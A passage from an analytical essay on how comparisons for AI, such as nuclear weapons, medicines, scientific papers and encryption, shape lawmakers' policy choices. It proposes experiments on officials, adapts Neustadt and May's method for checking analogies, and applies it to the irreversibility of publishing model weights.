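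The plan's recommendations are broad, near-term and advisory, which suits a state that wants to move quickly. But the members also gave reasons for this that were unrelated to how they pictured AI: the council could only advise, agencies were short of staff, and new rights that people could enforce would need legislation. As one member put it, "the strategic roadmap has recommendations, the budget has mandates". An interview can show that someone thinks of AI as a race, but that person may not know whether the metaphor changed their advice. In the best-known metaphor experiment, hardly any participants named the metaphor as an influence.

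### A direct test on officials

Experiments so far have tested messages about AI on legislators, but have not measured the legislators' policy preferences. Studies of risk framing among politicians and officials did not mention AI. A direct test would give groups of officials short briefings on frontier AI that differ only in the comparison used. One group might read that a frontier model is like a nuclear weapon, another that it is like a nuclear power station, and a third would read a description with no comparison.

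The test should then ask officials to choose between policies rather than say how worried they are. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a useful model for this, a conjoint experiment on AI rules run in December 2025 in seven countries, including China, India and the United States. Participants in such an experiment choose between packages whose features vary at random, which reveals how much each feature matters to them. Officials could choose between packages that combined different licences, liability rules, export controls and treaties. If the power station comparison made them favour licences and the weapon comparison made them favour treaties, that would be good evidence that a comparison can influence which institution officials choose.

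The main difficulty is finding enough officials. For the usual standard of an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, the number of people needed in each group is roughly:

*n* ≈ 16 / *d*²

Here *d* is the size of the effect in standard deviations. The average for political metaphors is 0.11, which gives 16 / 0.0121, or about 1,300 people in each group. A study with three groups would need about 4,000 people, more than half of all the state legislators in the United States. A survey as small as Jacobson and colleagues', with 129 people in two groups, could reliably detect only effects of about 0.5 or larger. A null result from so few people would be almost no evidence that metaphors of ordinary strength have no effect.

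Asking the same questions before and after the briefing would help, because the researchers could then allow for what each person already thought. If the two sets of answers had a correlation of 0.7, each group would need only about half as many people:

1,300 × (1 − 0.7²) ≈ 660

Three groups would then need about 2,000 officials. That is realistic, since Banuri and colleagues recruited 2,878 staff from two organisations, with response rates of 43% at the World Bank and 72% at DfID. A large government department could probably run the test on its own employees.

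The researchers would also need to know that the briefing could change anyone's mind. Hou and colleagues included their articles on catastrophic risk partly to check that a single reading session could produce a measurable change. A fourth group of officials could read something similarly strong. If even that had no effect, a null result for the metaphors would be hard to interpret. Repeating the questions a month later would show whether any effect lasted. Some officials could also read two rival comparisons, as they would encounter at a real hearing.

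Survey answers aren't votes, but researchers could get closer to real decisions by adapting the 2021 email experiment. They could email every state legislator one of two comparisons for AI, with links to several draft bills, such as one that creates a licensing agency and one that lets injured people sue. Clicks would show which remedy each legislator wanted to read about, and researchers could check a year later which bills each had sponsored.

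## How can an explainer choose and check a comparison?

The experiments on officials haven't happened yet, but people still have to explain AI to them. An explainer can at least check whether a comparison conveys the intended point and which policy it implies. Historians who advise governments have a simple method for checking precedents, which explainers can adapt to technology.

### Two columns on a sheet of paper

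Richard Neustadt and Ernest May of Harvard set out the method in *Thinking in Time* (1986). They had studied cases in which officials seized on the first precedent that came to mind. In 1976, for example, a soldier at Fort Dix in New Jersey died of swine flu, and the US government decided to vaccinate the whole country. The Centers for Disease Control had deliberately played down the 1918 pandemic in its briefing, but a health official brought it up in a memo to the White House. More than 40 million people had the vaccine. The pandemic never came, and the government stopped the programme that December after some recipients developed a rare form of paralysis.

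According to the Belfer Center's *Applied History Manifesto*, May told policymakers to write an analogy at the top of a page, draw a line down the middle, and list similarities on one side and differences on the other. Anyone who couldn't think of at least three of each was to consult a historian. For an AI analogy, it would also be useful to consult an engineer.

Donato (2024), in *A Framework for Foresight*, adds two more of Neustadt and May's steps. Officials should separate what they know from what is unclear and what they presume. They should also ask what new evidence would change a presumption. This is called "Alexander's question" after Russell Alexander, a public health professor who put it to his fellow advisers during the swine flu affair.

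Neustadt and May's best example of good practice is the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. According to Donato, President Kennedy's advisers used few analogies and examined the ones they used. They dropped comparisons with the Suez crisis and the Berlin blockade, but the comparison between a surprise air strike on Cuba and Pearl Harbor helped persuade Kennedy not to order one. The example is encouraging, but Kennedy also had spy-plane photographs and a good deal of luck. Nobody seems to have tested whether officials who draw up the two columns make better decisions.

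An explainer has to judge which differences affect the point at issue. Counting similarities and differences is not enough. FPRI (2016), an American foreign policy institute, points out that the differences between two historical situations almost always outnumber the similarities, and the same is true of AI and anything it is compared to.

According to Kritik Bakış's *Are America and China Condemned to Repeat History?*, May argued in 1973 that an analogy should help "to point out criteria for a choice" and not dictate the choice. Comparing AI with a new drug, for instance, can prompt a committee to ask whether outsiders have checked a model for side effects, but it doesn't show that AI needs the drug regulator's procedures.

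### Five checks

In the survey for the Institute for Law & AI, Maas suggests some questions to ask about any AI metaphor, including what it hides and what other metaphors someone could have chosen. Together with the two columns, they suggest a short procedure:

1. Write down the one feature of AI that the listener needs to understand.
2. List the likenesses and differences, and mark those that affect this feature.
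3. Follow the comparison to the policy it suggests and the agency that would run it.
4. Find a rival source that shares the feature but suggests a different policy.
5. Tell the listener where the comparison fails.

The third step is necessary because people infer more from a comparison than the speaker mentions. Once they see that two things share a structure, they tend to assume other facts about the source also hold for the target, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Analogy* explains. The columns help because comparing two things also makes some differences easier to notice. Someone who compares a model with a drug may realise that an approved drug stays the same, whereas a developer can update a model every few weeks.

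Maas warns that when people skip such checks, a single prominent comparison hides the alternatives. It may leave out an important trait of the technology, and it can prevent people from understanding the technology on its own terms. Laws based on a poor comparison can be ineffective or even dangerous, especially once the comparison is entrenched.

Precise legal terms can also go wrong. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans nuclear weapons in orbit, but Maas notes that it did not account for a Soviet system that could send a warhead through space without technically putting it in orbit. American export controls in the 1990s treated fast computers as dangerous, but their limits were too rigid. By 1999, Apple was advertising a desktop computer that exceeded one of them.

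### Explaining why a release cannot be undone

Suppose a committee is considering rules for companies that publish their models' weights, and an explainer wants the members to understand that publication can't be undone. A company that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it, as the shutdown of two American models in June 2026 showed. Once a company publishes the weights, anyone can download them and run the model without the company's help. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first Llama model only to approved researchers. Somebody posted them on a public forum about a week later, and copies kept circulating after Meta asked websites to remove them.

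The amount of harm a release does is less clear. The largest models need expensive chips, and today's best model may look ordinary in two years, so the danger may not last even though the release is permanent. As for Alexander's question, a reliable way to make published weights stop working on command would change the presumption that nobody can undo a release.

| Comparison | What it conveys | What it distorts | Rule it suggests |
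|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing a scientific paper | Readers keep their copies even if the author retracts it | A paper describes how to do something, while a model can do it | Publish by default, with review of the few dangerous cases |
| Disclosing a software flaw | Attackers can learn about it at the same time as defenders | Somebody can usually fix a software flaw | Warn defenders first and publish after a deadline |
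| Exporting nuclear material | The exporter loses direct control over its use | The buyer can't copy it, and the exporter can sometimes get it back | License each sale and inspect the buyer |

The first two comparisons come from a real dispute over limits on publishing AI systems. Maas describes how some people resist these limits because they see AI as an open science, while others draw on cybersecurity, where sharing information can help defenders. Maas thinks both sides may misjudge whether attackers or defenders gain more. Disclosing a software flaw has traditionally favoured defenders because the maker can fix it. But if a model writes convincing messages for fraudsters, the weakness is people's trust, which a software patch can't fix.

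The software comparison works better for a model that is good at finding flaws in programs. Before publishing the weights, its developer could give the makers of important software a few months to use the model and fix much of what it finds. So the same comparison may suit one capability of a model and mislead people about another.

Nuclear material sounds the most serious of the three, but it fails on the feature the explainer wants to convey, because it can be taken back. The United States has spent decades recovering highly enriched uranium that it once supplied to research reactors abroad. Export licences also need a named buyer, and a company that posts weights online has none, so applying the rule to published weights would amount to a ban. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) also finds important differences between governing physical and nonphysical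 assets.

Vermeer's report for RAND, an American research organisation, also compares AI with encryption, which is a good alternative comparison here. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting messages, and it soon spread abroad. The US government, which treated strong encryption as a munition, investigated him for about three years and then dropped the case. Like a model, PGP was a working tool that anyone could copy. But the comparison suggests that controls are futile. It may also make a dangerous model seem harmless, because encryption mainly protects its users.

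The scientific paper is probably the best of the table's three comparisons for explaining irreversibility alone, as long as the explainer immediately adds its main limit. An explainer might say, "Nobody can recall the copies, just as nobody can recall a published paper. But people can run the model without the understanding they would need to use a paper." This doesn't settle whether the company should publish, which depends on what the model can do.

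The explainer should also tell the committee that irreversibility has advantages. A hospital that relied on a downloaded model wouldn't lose it in a shutdown like the one in June, and researchers can study published weights without asking the developer. An explainer who mentions only the danger is framing the issue, even if every word is accurate.

### What people who brief lawmakers report

The most detailed practical advice comes from ControlAI, a group that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025) describes the group's meetings with British parliamentarians between late 2024 and May 2025. About 80–85% of the parliamentarians were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly through occasional use of chatbots. One staffer thought ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes".

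García Martínez often argues that AI companies should have to show that their products are safe first, as other high-risk industries do, and uses bridges, medicines and aircraft as examples. Lawmakers usually understand the point, but the conversation can drift to bridges or medicines and use up a short meeting. A comparison that needs a lot of explaining may therefore take more time than it saves.

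Parliamentarians also need something they can repeat to colleagues and constituents, and García Martínez recommends "AI is grown, not built" as a memorable line. But it fits poorly with the bridge comparison. Engineers can calculate a bridge's strength because they designed every part of it, and a lawmaker who remembers both comparisons might ask how anyone could do that for something grown. The medicine comparison avoids this problem, because regulators can approve a drug based on trial results even if nobody fully understands how it works.

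One in three of the lawmakers agreed to support ControlAI's campaign statement. That is impressive for the campaign but weak evidence for any particular comparison, because the group didn't compare how similar lawmakers responded to different versions. Its briefings also included polls, press articles and the names of famous scientists and executives who had signed the 2023 statement on extinction. García Martínez stresses how much those names helped, because the warning no longer came from a stranger.

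By February 2026, García Martínez had given 140 introductory briefings, and more than 100 parliamentarians had supported the campaign. Staffers and MPs had predicted that nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction", so even insiders can misjudge which wording will put politicians off. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez advises giving every party the same message and saying how certain each claim is. An explainer should also suggest a next step for the lawmaker, since one parliamentarian complained of being able to "go home very aware" and still not know what to do.

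This advice would be just as useful to someone who thinks the extinction warnings are exaggerated. A lawmaker who repeats a memorable line will probably drop its caveats, so the line itself should include any important limit.

Technology companies and sceptics of extinction risk seem to have published little comparable advice, although García Martínez reports that companies often lobby parliamentarians about AI's benefits. Their preferred comparisons are easy to find, however. IBM's Christina Montgomery told the Senate that AI was a tool, and Narayanan and Kapoor compare it with electricity. A legislator's staff could apply the same five checks to these as to ControlAI's bridge comparison. RAND observes that people already use analogies for AI to justify models of governance, so it makes sense to ask each side which model it wants.

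### Can a description avoid metaphor?

Explainers may be unable to describe AI without any metaphor, if the linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson are right. They argued in 1980 that people understand abstract ideas through more concrete ones, and Stone (2026) draws on their work in *Narrative Frames*. The standard vocabulary of AI supports their argument, since models "learn", have "memory" and pay "attention". Even García Martínez's explanation of "grown, not built" describes neural networks as inspired by the brain.

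Definitions don't solve the problem either. Maas cites a study which found that AI researchers more often defined AI by its technical functions, while policymakers more often defined it by human-like performance. The study suggested that defining AI by human-like performance might direct policy towards future threats.

Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, show how hard it is to avoid relying on analogies. They criticize an "analogy trap" in which each comparison brings its own rules. People who see AI as a platform turn to content moderation and data protection, for example, while those who see it as critical infrastructure turn to testing and certification. Their remedy is to treat some AI systems as a fourth actor in society, the "Digital Gorilla", alongside people, the state and enterprises. They can fairly reply that "actor" describes what the systems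 do without making them persons. But "gorilla" is plainly a metaphor, and it might lead a committee to think about confining AI systems.

Some metaphors matter much more than others. Hardly anyone draws a legal conclusion from the word "weights", but a company accused of copying books to train a model would like a judge to hear "learning" and think of a student in a library. One test is to replace the word with a plainer description and see whether the argument still works. "The company used copies of the books to adjust the numbers in its model" isn't neutral either, but comparing it with "the model learned from the books" shows how much of the argument depends on "learning".

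An explainer probably doesn't need a comparison if a sentence or two of ordinary language will convey the feature. One comparison can help when the mechanism is unfamiliar and time is short. For a decision about laws or institutions, several are safer. The political scientist Alexander George called drawing lessons from a single case dangerous, and ASPI's *Another Munich crisis?* credits Neustadt and May with the view that a wider range of analogies often leads to more productive thinking than one hackneyed one. Stone's list of 49 common frames could help someone who can't think of an alternative. A written briefing has room for several comparisons and their limits, but plain description is often better for a short answer at a hearing.

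### Choosing a comparison because it persuades

Andrew Mumford, a scholar of international relations, argues that since the "War on Terror" began, policymakers have increasingly chosen analogies to justify a policy rather than to work out what to do. Anyone who wants a particular AI law faces the same temptation. Someone who favours a treaty will find it convenient to compare AI to nuclear weapons, and someone who opposes new rules will prefer to compare it to a tool.

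A persuasive comparison is acceptable if it persuades by making something true easier to see, but not if the speaker knows it is misleading on the point at issue. Lawmakers rely on explainers because they can't check the technology for themselves, and the crime experiments suggest they may not notice a metaphor's influence either. These are reasons not to mislead them, even for a campaigner who expects human extinction and might think a little distortion is justified to avoid it.

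The campaigner probably wouldn't gain much, because metaphors usually shift opinions only slightly. And a lawmaker who discovers the distortion may distrust the rest of the briefing.

In *The Honest Broker* (2007), the political scientist Roger Pielke distinguishes advocates, who try to narrow a policymaker's choices, from honest brokers, who try to widen or clarify them. Both roles are legitimate, but a committee needs to know which one a witness is playing. An advocate can say at the start which policy they want and who pays them. Someone invited as a neutral expert should also offer the best comparison in favor of a policy they dislike. Before using any comparison, either could ask whether they would still consider it accurate if an opponent used it to argue for the opposite law.
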